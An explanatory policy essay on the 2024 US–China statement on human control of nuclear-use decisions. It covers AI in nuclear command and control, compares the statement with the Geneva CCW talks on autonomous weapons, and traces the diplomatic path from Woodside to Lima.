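# Narrow two-state commitments on AI: the 2024 US–China statement on human control of nuclear weapons and what it can teach

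## What the United States and China agreed in November 2024

On 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that human beings should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was their governments' first joint statement on artificial intelligence (AI) and nuclear weapons. It is one sentence long and does not require either country to give up weapons, admit inspectors or change procedures. Biden had nine weeks left in office when he made it.

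### The meeting and the sentence

Biden and Xi met in Lima on the margins of the yearly summit of APEC, a forum of Asia-Pacific economies. They had met in person twice during Biden's presidency, in Bali in 2022 and at Woodside, California, in 2023. Senior officials previewed the Lima meeting for reporters in a call that the White House (2024) later published. They expected the meeting to be the two men's last as presidents. Donald Trump had just won the US election and would take office on 20 January 2025. The officials promised no long list of results and gave no hint of a statement on nuclear weapons.

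The official transcript, the White House's *Remarks in a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China in Lima* (2024), records that the opening remarks began at 4:06 p.m. in the Delfines Hotel. Xi hosted, because the two leaders took turns, and he spoke first. He addressed some of his remarks to the next US administration, saying China was ready to work with it, and attacked US limits on technology exports. In his opening remarks, Biden mentioned AI only to note that experts from both countries had met to discuss its risks. NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reports that the talks lasted 90 minutes and covered Taiwan, the war in Ukraine, North Korean troops, cyberattacks, trade and fentanyl.

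The account that the White House published that day covers AI in one paragraph. In its middle sentence, Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." That sentence does not mention AI, so readers have to infer the connection from the sentences around it. In the one before, the leaders affirm the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, and in the one after, they stress that the military should develop AI prudently and responsibly. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024) lists the same point about nuclear weapons among the meeting's "common understandings", though the two governments' published versions differ in places. Analysts at the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, compared the two accounts and found that the American one largely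 repeated the previous year's, with the nuclear sentence as the only notable addition.

### How the White House explained it

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, briefed reporters the same day, and the White House transcript of that briefing is the fullest official explanation of the sentence's purpose. Sullivan presented it as the first such statement by the United States and China. The commitment was new for China, but the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in nuclear decisions, both in its own policy review and in a joint paper with Britain and France, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026).

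When a reporter asked how imminent the threat was, Sullivan said he did not believe anyone was about to hand control of nuclear weapons to AI. He was worried about a "long-term strategic risk" that two major nuclear powers, both strong in AI, might be unable to agree on "basically anything in those spaces." He defended the modest text by saying "You need to start somewhere," with basic principles, and build from there. By this reasoning, reaching an agreement mattered more than what Washington and Beijing had promised in it.

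Sullivan distinguished arms control, which concerns how many weapons a state has and where it deploys them, from nuclear risk reduction, which he used to mean practices for avoiding mistakes and miscalculation. The Lima statement was a form of risk reduction. He would not predict further steps, which he said were up to China. When reporters asked whether Beijing had changed its position, he replied only that the two sides had reached an agreement they had not reached at Woodside. He answered "No, obviously not" when asked whether he had any assurance that Trump would carry it out.

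Sullivan called the sentence important, but he also conceded that it did not respond to an immediate danger and that nobody had promised to maintain it after January. Those concessions are the most useful part of the briefing for judging the statement's worth, because an adviser at the last summit of a presidency has good reason to talk up the result.

### The chain that ends in a decision

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures and systems that warn of attack, advise leaders, and order and carry out the use of nuclear weapons. Specialists often add "communications" and abbreviate the term as NC3. By some estimates the American version has about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), and maintaining and modernizing them will cost $154 billion between 2025 and 2034.

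In outline, the American chain starts with infrared satellites that detect a missile launch and ground radars that track what is coming. A central warning system combines readings from two independent kinds of sensor, such as radar and infrared, so that a fault in one kind is less likely to be mistaken for an attack. The assessment goes to the president and military leaders, who confer. If the president orders a strike, hardened satellites and relay aircraft carry the order to the bombers, submarines and missile silos.

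"The decision to use nuclear weapons" may involve different processes in the United States and China. In the United States, Russia and France, the leader alone can order a nuclear strike, while China may require a collective body to authorize it, according to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm. The United States and Russia also keep missiles ready to launch on warning of an attack that has not yet landed, which can leave their leaders only minutes to decide. China has typically stored its warheads apart from its launchers in peacetime, which slows any launch, although US officials have claimed that it may be moving towards launch on warning as well.

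### Where AI enters the chain

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found that discussion of AI in these systems centres on warning, targeting and decision support. AI is attractive for warning because software can search far more sensor data than a human crew can, and if it spots an attack earlier, leaders have more time to think. But it can also report an attack that is not happening or miss a real one.

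Human judgement can matter well before the decision to use nuclear weapons, as it did during a false alarm in 1983. A new, partly automated Soviet warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, found it odd that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew that the system had barely been tested. He judged the alarm false and did not report an attack. The system had mistaken sunlight passing through clouds for missiles, according to Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025), and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for breaking protocol. He had no authority to launch anything, but he had to decide whether to believe the system's warning.

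Decision-support software gathers information, sorts it or recommends actions, but leaves the formal decision to a person. SIPRI divides what this software does into describing (a map of where enemy forces are), predicting (where they will be tomorrow) and prescribing (a ranked list of responses). Even a system that only describes can push its user towards escalation by the way it presents the facts. Users also tend to accept a machine's output without checking it, a habit that psychologists call automation bias. An operator with only minutes to decide may have no time to check, even if they understand the system perfectly.

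The quality of the advice would depend on the task. Software is good at predicting where a ballistic missile will land, because that is a matter of physics. Inferring what an adversary's leader intends is harder, and there have been few nuclear crises from which a system could learn. SIPRI cites a 2024 study in which large language models, the technology behind chatbots, often chose more escalatory options than human participants in fictional crises. That evidence is limited to the models of 2024 in invented scenarios, and no state is known to have put such a model in its nuclear command chain. SIPRI's more lasting conclusion is that decision support raises nuclear risk less by removing people from the process than by weakening the conditions they need to exercise sound judgement.

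Plans for such support are well advanced. Joint All-Domain Command and Control is a US programme to connect the sensors and commanders of all the armed services and use AI to analyse the incoming information. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that integrating nuclear command and control is one of the programme's five lines of effort. General Anthony Cotton, who led the command responsible for US nuclear forces, said the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

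Nobody in Washington proposes to let software decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a precedent for automating that decision: the Soviet "dead hand", a system for ordering retaliation if an attack had cut off the leadership. It adds that automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. If that is right, Sullivan's long-term risk is real, and it may be greatest in countries that were not at the Lima meeting.

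### Autonomous weapons and frontier AI

The Lima statement does not regulate autonomous weapons, another subject that comes up whenever governments discuss military AI. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. For example, a drone that a soldier releases over an area to find and strike tanks by itself is autonomous, while one that a pilot steers onto a tank by remote control is not. States have discussed such weapons at the United Nations since 2014.

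Nuclear matters are not as clearly separate as the definitions suggest. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. Conventional weapons can also affect nuclear systems. Su and colleagues note that in 2024 and 2025 Ukraine used AI-guided drones to damage Russian early-warning radars and strategic bombers. A state that loses its radars this way may fear that a nuclear attack is next, even if neither side has handed any nuclear decision to a machine.

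Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Unlike a program that only classifies radar tracks, a frontier system can write software, analyse intelligence or advise a general. Private companies build these systems mostly for civilian customers. On a call previewing the Lima meeting, US officials said that the two sides had recognized "the novel risks posed by frontier AI models" and had begun difficult but productive talks about them. The published account of the meeting contains only general language about AI risks and safety, and sets no limit on what either country may build.

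### What kind of promise it was

The Lima statement reached the public through readouts, the meeting summaries that each government writes and publishes separately. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024) prints the two together. The Chinese text gives most of its length to Xi's seven lessons for the relationship, while the American text gives most of its length to Biden's complaints and the areas of cooperation. Sullivan told reporters that the US readout would state the nuclear sentence as an agreement, but the published text uses the verb "affirmed".

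A treaty is a written agreement that states intend to be binding under international law. A political commitment is a promise between states that is not meant to be legally binding. Under the US Code of Federal Regulations, documents with political or moral weight, such as the 1975 Helsinki Final Act on security and cooperation in Europe, are not international agreements unless the parties intend them to be legally binding. The International Law Commission, the UN body that codifies international law, is working on its own definition of non-binding agreements. The draft presented to the Commission in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife 2026) defines them as written agreements that "as such" create no rights or obligations under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. For instance, a non-binding text may later help lawyers interpret a treaty.

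Governments choose non-binding instruments for their convenience. The U.S. government's *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments* praises their flexibility, and the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements* says they can still carry significant moral and political incentives to comply. It is less clear how strong those incentives are when the commitment is a single sentence in two separate summaries.

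A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step, such as a hotline or an advance notification, that reduces the risk of misunderstanding without limiting forces. The United States and China took one in 2024, when for the first time each notified the other before test-launching an intercontinental ballistic missile. The Lima statement has the same purpose, but compliance with it is harder to check. A state knows whether it was notified before a launch, but it receives no comparable sign that the other state is keeping a human in charge of its nuclear weapons.

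Put together, these distinctions mark out a type: the narrow two-state commitment. It has three features.

- Two states make it, without waiting for anyone else. The 2022 paper by the United States, Britain and France falls outside the type, and so do the UN talks.
- It concerns one narrow point. Biden and Xi disagreed about Taiwan, Ukraine and semiconductors on the same afternoon, and the nuclear sentence did not depend on settling any of that.
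- The leaders make it themselves. Sullivan argued that in this relationship the tone comes from the top and officials take their direction from it, which gives a leader's sentence more force inside each government than its legal status would suggest. It also ties the sentence to two particular people, one of whom was about to leave.

A government that wants to make another promise of this type has to decide whether two leaders are the right forum, which subject to choose, and how to word the promise so that both sides understand it the same way. It also has to know how far a summit statement binds anyone, and whether a promise to continue what a state already does is worth making. Earlier promises between rivals offer some evidence on that. The practical difficulties are how either side could check that the other is keeping its word and what happens to the promise when a new president takes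 office. The largest question is whether such small steps could lead to agreements on frontier AI, where the two countries are competing hard and other states will also have influence.

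## Whether to negotiate between two leaders or among all states

On 15 November 2024, the 128 states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) finished a three-day meeting in Geneva. They had been discussing autonomous weapons for ten years and still had no treaty. The next day in Lima, Biden and Xi announced a joint position on human control of nuclear weapons. For a government choosing a forum, the contrast is some evidence that two parties can agree more easily than 128. But the states in Geneva were arguing about a different subject, and many of them wanted binding law, which nobody asked for in Lima.

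### How the convention works

The CCW is a UN treaty on weapons that its members consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its rules for particular weapons are in separate protocols, each covering one type of weapon and binding only the states that join it.

The 128 parties decide by consensus, which means that a text passes if none of them objects. A state that dislikes a text can let it pass by staying silent, but any single state can also block it. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), notes that the consensus rule made a weak compromise likely from the start.

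The parties meet briefly each year and hold a review conference every five years. They leave the drafting to an expert group made up of government delegations rather than independent scientists. Like the parties, the group works by consensus, so a reluctant government can block a passage in the draft, then the group's report, and then the parties' decision on what to do with the report.

From late 2024 the group worked through a "rolling text", which its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, revised between and during sessions. The text was divided into boxes. Delegations commented on one box at a time, and the chair then asked them to concentrate on the points where they disagreed. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, a newsletter that follows the talks, reports that before the last sessions the chair was urging delegations not to suggest new ideas. The group had ten days of formal meetings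 in 2026. By contrast, the parties skipped the general debate at their 2025 annual meeting and finished in 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will.

### From 2014 to the Seventh Review Conference

In December 2016, two years into the talks, the Fifth Review Conference set up the expert group. In 2023 the parties gave the group a more definite task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" (quoted in UN 2025), without prejudging what kind of instrument that would be. Both governments that wanted a treaty and those that wanted a voluntary document could accept that wording.

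Italy's Permanent Representation to the Conference on Disarmament (2026) announced that the group finished on the night of 4 September 2026 and that all 128 parties accepted the result. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, details the elements they accepted. The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of a weapon and technical components that can identify, select and attack targets without an operator's intervention. They exclude cases in which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing. People remain responsible for using such weapons. States should use them under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target, the duration and the area, be able to switch the weapon off where feasible, and guard against biased data and automation bias.

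This is far more detailed than the Lima statement, and none of Washington, Moscow and Beijing blocked it. But the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, objected in a working paper that the group had only confirmed general principles of existing law and had not agreed on any prohibitions. The final text did not include a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, although such a ban had broad support.

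The review conference in November had to decide what to do with the elements. The UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC had jointly urged states to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and several delegates repeated that call at the UN disarmament office's *Briefing by the Chair of the CCW GGE on LAWS*. By November, states could no longer meet that deadline, so they argued about the next mandate. The table compares the main proposals with the result.

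| | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft to the parties in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft to the parties in 2028 | 15 days a year |
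| Adopted mandate | An instrument whose legal force is still open | Report to the parties in 2028 | 10 days a year |

On the conference's first morning, 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Russian objections forced the chair to cancel some formal meetings, and delegates spent the last night arguing over a few words, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026). One of those words was "negotiate". Russia refused to allow it in the final report, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), and the parties settled on "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

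They finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The expert group now has until 2028 to write the instrument and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. The recommendation requires consensus, so the governments that refused to negotiate a treaty in 2026 can block it.

The Swiss foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward, in a release reproduced by Ziegler (2026) in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. ICRC (2026), however, regretted that the conference had failed to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding law. Both have a point, because the group has moved from listing elements to writing a document but has only twenty days of meetings over two years. The seven states had asked for twenty-five days in a single year. Some of the slowness therefore comes from the timetable, which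 the less willing governments helped to set, and would remain even with far fewer parties.

### Who wanted a treaty and who refused

The final document does not name the states that objected or give their reasons, so the names have to come from press reports and votes elsewhere. Reuters reported that around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted almost the same number of supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

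Three weeks earlier in New York, the disarmament committee of the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority, had held an even more lopsided vote. It called on the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument by 163 votes to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to 日本時事新聞. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted no, and China abstained. The 163 votes overstate support for a treaty, because a government could vote for negotiations in general without accepting binding rules or a deadline.

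Some governments' positions are unclear. France and Germany joined a group of 50 states that called in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), which summarizes the Guardian's reporting. A month later the same site, again summarizing the Guardian, listed both countries among those that preferred a non-binding agreement. They may have changed position under pressure, or supported negotiations while hoping for a softer result. This makes any exact count of the treaty's supporters somewhat doubtful.

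The United States and Russia, the two leading opponents, behaved differently. The United States argued in a working paper that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology changed, and that states could apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown that new legal limits were necessary. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) reports that diplomats told the Guardian the American delegates were looking for a compromise while Russia was filibustering, but it includes no Russian reply.

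According to the same account, China and Iran were among the states that supported or were willing to consider a new protocol. China's abstention in New York suggests that its support was lukewarm, but of the two countries that had agreed in Lima, the United States stood further from the majority in Geneva.

### The arithmetic of consent

There is a simple argument for keeping the number of parties small. Suppose each party accepts a given text with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that all *n* accept is then *pⁿ*.

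If each party's probability of accepting, *p*, is 0.99, two parties both accept 98% of the time (0.99² ≈ 0.98), but 128 parties all accept only 28% of the time (0.99¹²⁸ ≈ 0.28). For an even chance of agreement, *p* would have to be about 0.995 with 128 parties, but only about 0.71 with two.

However, limiting a negotiation to two leaders helps little if they fundamentally disagree about the subject. If each side independently has a 50% chance of accepting a proposal, both will accept it only 25% of the time.

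The model assumes that states decide independently, which can make its estimates badly misleading. In the October vote, five of the 177 participating states voted no, and these refusals were not random. Two came from the United States and Russia, which are both parties to the CCW and have invested heavily in military AI. The chance that they would agree to negotiate a treaty three weeks later was close to zero, and adding or removing a hundred willing states would not have changed it. Assuming independence would give a higher estimate. Since an abstention does not block consensus, one might set *p* at 172/177, or about 0.97, and calculate that 128 parties would all accept about 2.6% of the time.

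Whether or not the parties decide independently, the probability that all of them accept a treaty cannot exceed the probability that the least willing one does. If Russia had a 5% chance of accepting, the chance of agreement in any consensus forum that includes Russia would be at most 5%, whether the forum had 128 members or eight. If 125 parties were certain to accept and the United States, Russia and Israel each had a 50% chance of accepting, the treaty's chances would depend only on those three. It would have a 12.5% chance of success if they decided independently and a 50% chance if they always made the same decision.

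The calculation is also based on a fixed text, but diplomats spend most of their time changing the text. The Geneva conference eventually reached consensus because delegates kept weakening the mandate until Russia stopped objecting. Negotiating among many parties can therefore produce an agreement with very little in it instead of no agreement, and the same can happen between two parties.

A government that chooses a two-party forum mostly gains a say over who holds a veto. Russia could not obstruct the Lima statement because it took no part in the talks. If Washington and Beijing had taken up autonomous weapons by themselves, they would have avoided Russian and Israeli objections, but the United States would still have objected to a treaty. They might have managed a voluntary statement, which is the sort of outcome the United States was already arguing for in Geneva. American officials said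 that human control of autonomous weapons came up when Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen that same week.

### Fewer parties or a narrower subject

Lima and Geneva differed in both the number of parties and the breadth of the subject. The Lima statement concerns one decision about one class of weapon. The Geneva talks concern "autonomous weapons", which could include anything from a ship's automatic missile defence to a drone that hunts individual people, and governments' interests vary across that range. Cases where only one of these differences applies would help show which mattered more.

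| | Narrow subject | Broad subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Two parties** | Lima statement, 2024: agreed, not binding | US–China talks on AI risks, 2024: general language, no limits |
| **Many parties** | CCW protocol on blinding lasers, 1995: agreed, binding on the states that join | CCW talks on autonomous weapons, since 2014: elements agreed, no treaty |

States negotiated the laser protocol under the same convention and the same consensus rule. It covers only lasers designed to blind people, and specialists often cite it as a ban that states agreed before anyone had used the weapon in war. By May 2026 it had 111 parties. The 2024 talks between the United States and China on AI risks had a broader subject and only two participants. No other state could obstruct them, but they still produced only general language.

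So both narrow subjects led to agreement, and neither broad one has led to any limit, regardless of the number of parties. On this evidence, the narrowness of the subject mattered more than how many states took part.

However, there are only four cases, and they differ in other ways. In 1995 the Cold War had recently ended and the convention had fewer members. A subject can also look narrow because few armed forces care much about it, in which case their indifference explains the agreement better than narrowness does. That possibility matters when choosing nuclear decisions as a subject.

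The proposal in the Geneva talks to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons failed even though it was fairly narrow and had wide support. One might also expect commanders to have little use for a weapon they cannot predict. Narrowness was therefore not enough, and the consensus rule and the particular governments using it must have contributed to the failure.

The opening-day dispute supports the same conclusion. Russia delayed a conference on weapons by contesting the rights of observers, which are unrelated to how a drone selects its target. Two leaders have no observers to admit or rules of procedure to adopt, so there is less for either of them to obstruct. Either can still refuse the substance, but it is then clear who refused and what they refused.

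The most neglected difference between the two forums may be how binding the result would be. The Lima statement is a political commitment. In September 2026 the 128 parties in Geneva also accepted a non-binding text, more demanding than the Lima statement, but they could not agree on whether to start negotiating a treaty. Saying that two leaders succeeded where 128 states failed therefore compares a political commitment with a treaty. Both forums have produced non-binding texts, though Geneva took far longer. Washington and Beijing also needed some time, since they had not agreed on the nuclear point at Woodside a year before Lima.

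### What the slow forum offers

A forum of 128 states may be slower than talks between two, but its most important advantage is that it gives a say to states that are likely to suffer the harm. Reuters names Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East as places where the use of autonomous weapons is causing alarm. Sudan would have no part in a US–China agreement on such weapons. Two leading arms producers could agree on rules that protected their own forces from each other but left them free to use or sell the same weapons elsewhere, and neither would have a reason to object. The case for negotiating without other countries therefore weakens as the agreement affects them more. The Lima statement did not raise this problem, because no third country loses anything if Washington and Beijing keep people in charge of their nuclear weapons.

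Even the CCW does not include every state. It has 128 parties, while the UN has 193 members, and states outside the convention can at best observe. On the last day in Geneva, the exclusion of several non-parties led to a protest in which the Egyptian delegation shouted at the chair.

Law made in such a forum can also outlast the people who made it, because a state that joins a protocol is still bound when its government changes. The laser protocol is 31 years old, and hardly any of the leaders in office when states adopted it are still in office. The Lima statement came with no guarantee that it would bind later governments. Slow talks can also produce useful text even when they stall. The expert group will start in March 2027 from a definition and a list of measures that 128 states have already accepted, and two leaders who wanted to make a statement on autonomous weapons could borrow that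 language instead of writing their own.

Permanence is worth less if the states that matter stay out. In 2024 Japan's government told the UN that it wanted "effective rules" with all the technologically advanced states taking part, rather than legally binding provisions. 日本時事新聞 argues that this still makes sense. Russia, North Korea and Japan's ally, the United States, voted against the October resolution, and China abstained. A protocol without those four would restrict Japan but not its neighbours' weapons. This is also the best defence of consensus, because the veto that made the Geneva mandate so weak is needed to keep the major military powers in the talks.

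Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should consider a process outside the CCW. Such a process could be quick. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. But the United States, Russia and China have not joined either of those treaties. A government worried mainly about what those three might do would get a good treaty that does not bind them.

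A government can pursue both forums at once. The United States and China both belong to the CCW, and an agreement between their leaders on autonomous weapons could change what their delegations will accept there. If the United States came to accept a binding protocol before the expert group reports in 2028, one of the largest objections would be gone. Russia's objection would remain, and under the consensus rule it would be enough to block the protocol.

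## Why nuclear decisions were chosen and autonomous weapons were not

Once a government has picked a forum, it needs a subject on which the other side might agree. Washington had one in mind nearly four years before Xi agreed to a statement on it in Lima. In January 2021, according to the Arms Control Association, an official US commission on AI and national security recommended that key states affirm that only humans can authorize the use of nuclear weapons. The commission also wanted Washington to discuss AI and crisis stability with Russia and with China.

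### What the United States had already promised

Britain moved first, committing in its June 2022 defence AI strategy to keep human political control of its nuclear weapons however it used AI, and encouraging other nuclear states to do the same. That summer Britain, France and the United States produced a paper for a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), in which they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" nuclear decisions. In October 2022 the Biden administration used nearly the same wording, which covers more than the Lima sentence does, in its Nuclear Posture Review, the official statement of US nuclear policy.

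The promise of human control was the seventh of nine points in the joint paper. In the third, the three governments committed themselves to transparency about nuclear policy, doctrine and budgets, and encouraged other states to do the same. They also condemned Russia's war in Ukraine and its nuclear rhetoric. To endorse the whole paper, China would have had to accept these positions as well as human control.

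Washington then tried to recruit more countries. In February 2023 it put the human-control clause into a voluntary declaration on the responsible military use of AI, but by November it had taken the clause out. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department's senior arms control official, said many governments had welcomed the clause, but she did not want it to become a "stumbling block" for others. It is unclear which states besides China objected, according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI 'risk and safety' talks with China* (2023) reports that 45 countries had joined the United States in endorsing the declaration by November. In this case, it was harder to win support for the narrow nuclear clause than for a broad text on military AI.

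### From Woodside to Lima

Shortly before Biden and Xi met at Woodside in November 2023, two sources told the South China Morning Post to expect a pledge not to use AI in autonomous weapons or to control nuclear warheads. *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons* (Patrick, Magnier and Wang) called it a landmark agreement. The leaders agreed to much less. On AI, the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) mentions only government talks on the risks of advanced systems. The leaders did not set up formal discussions on nuclear command. Biden's aides said Sullivan would keep talking to Wang Yi, China's chief foreign affairs official.

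There is little other evidence that the two governments considered a pledge on autonomous weapons. A US official said before the summit that he did not expect any agreement on AI, and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense doubted that either country would accept a ban. When Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund described what the White House wanted, she mentioned only nuclear command and control. The United States may never have asked China for a pledge on autonomous weapons.

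China was reluctant to discuss nuclear risks at all, although many experts expected the nuclear promise to be easy. Joe Wang, a former National Security Council official, told Breaking Defense that "even the craziest dictator can probably agree" to it. At a separate meeting that November, US officials proposed missile-launch notifications, a crisis hotline and measures to avoid clashes in space. *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that six months later China had given no substantive response and had declined a second meeting.

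The United States made its request publicly. In a June 2023 speech, Sullivan raised the idea of a global accord under which AI could never authorize the use of nuclear weapons without a human in the decision, according to Deccan Herald. On 2 May 2024, Paul Dean, a State Department arms control official, repeated the appeal, saying that Washington "would welcome a similar statement by China and the Russian Federation", The News International reported.

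Twelve days later, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the AI talks agreed at Woodside. Neither the White House (2024) statement nor the Chinese account translated by Geopolitechs mentions nuclear weapons or lists anyone from a defence ministry. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about US restrictions on their AI industry. As the talks opened, the AI expert Paul Scharre said that strict human control over nuclear weapons "seems a low bar to clear" (Keaten, 2024, *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*).

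China declined again in September, at a summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. The summit's "Blueprint for Action" repeated the 2022 wording on human control. According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024), 61 of the 96 countries present endorsed it and about 30, including China, India and Israel, did not. The organizers had excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. China had signed the less formal call to action at the first of these summits, in 2023, so it was not boycotting the forum.

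In October Biden issued a national security memorandum on AI. *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (Nover, 2024) reports that the memorandum prohibited using AI to get around existing procedures for launching nuclear weapons. The following month Xi accepted the Lima sentence. Beijing put its version in the last sentence of the main body of its readout, which the Lowy Institute took as a possible sign of reluctance.

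### What experts had agreed in private

By then, a group of American and Chinese experts had agreed on the nuclear point. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had been running a Track 2 (unofficial) dialogue on AI and national security since October 2019. At a Brookings event published as *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), participants said they had met eleven times, in third countries or online, and had published nothing for the first few years.

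Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue, said these were among its most useful products. The memos made it harder for each country to believe that the other did not understand the dangers, a belief that would give both a reason to rush their own systems into service.

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote crisis scenarios for the group in which either country could have caused the accident, so nobody had to defend their own government. Even the earliest scenarios included AI and nuclear use. Later, experts from both countries played on the same teams. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese participant, recalled that almost everyone kept stressing the need for a human in the loop.

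They also compiled a glossary because they kept finding they used the same words differently. They compared their governments' official definitions instead of negotiating common ones. The first six entries, none of them specifically nuclear, included unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, and human-machine interaction, according to the Brookings Institution's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*.

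By the spring of 2024 the teams had agreed that humans must control the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Colin Kahl, who led the American team, later said with pride that Biden and Xi had endorsed this principle. The US government had publicly adopted it in 2022, so Washington can hardly have got the idea from the experts. But they may have helped show both governments that specialists in China found it acceptable. Kahl had been a senior Pentagon official under Biden, so he was well placed to pass that on, but no participant described how the principle reached the leaders.

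Other unofficial channels were open. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that one group that met in Thailand in May 2024 discussed both autonomous weapons and nuclear command. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) notes that former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger discussed AI risks with Xi in 2023.

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had also agreed that AI-enabled weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control, but Biden and Xi did not adopt that principle in Lima. Agreement among experts therefore cannot explain why the leaders made a promise about nuclear decisions but not about AI-enabled weapons.

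### Why China resisted a promise it could keep

As far as outsiders can tell, China could have made the promise in 2023 without changing anything. Since its first successful nuclear test in 1964, it has had an unconditional policy of not using nuclear weapons first, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2016). In keeping with that policy, it stored its warheads away from their launchers. In *No First Use Can Still Help to Reduce US-China Nuclear Risks*, Mount (2024) regards this as a signal that the policy is sincere, because China accepted that the warheads would be easier to destroy. Software that could launch weapons by itself would seem to be of little use to such a force.

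The United States now believes that China keeps part of its force at higher readiness, which makes China's past practice a less reliable guide to what it will want later. Still, China's public position in 2024 was close to the American one. That March, its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, said countries should keep weapon systems under human control "at all times", according to GZERO Media's *Keep the nuclear codes away from that robot*.

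Tong Zhao, a nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, has suggested several reasons for China's reluctance. In APLN's *Why US-China Rivalry 'Impedes' Global Efforts to Regulate Artificial Intelligence*, he says Beijing may have feared pressure to reveal more about its nuclear weapons and command systems. The 2022 paper would have given Beijing some grounds for that fear, since it put the promise of human control alongside a call for transparency. Zhao also thinks China was wary of commitments that might constrain it, and was delaying its participation in international rules on AI to protest US chip export controls.

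Zhao told Breaking Defense that China often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged. The word appeared in the titles of the 2022 paper and the 2023 declaration, and in the name of the Seoul summit. But the objection cannot have been absolute, because according to the White House, Xi agreed in Lima that the military should develop AI responsibly.

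In Lima, Sullivan declined to explain China's refusal in Seoul, but he said more fourteen months later. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, Sullivan (2026) writes that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate. He says that the Chinese are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk, and that Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies. An agreement with Washington would therefore have exposed a difference between Beijing and Moscow. Sullivan knows more than most about what happened in the negotiations, but he is inferring China's motives and has an interest in presenting the result as hard-won.

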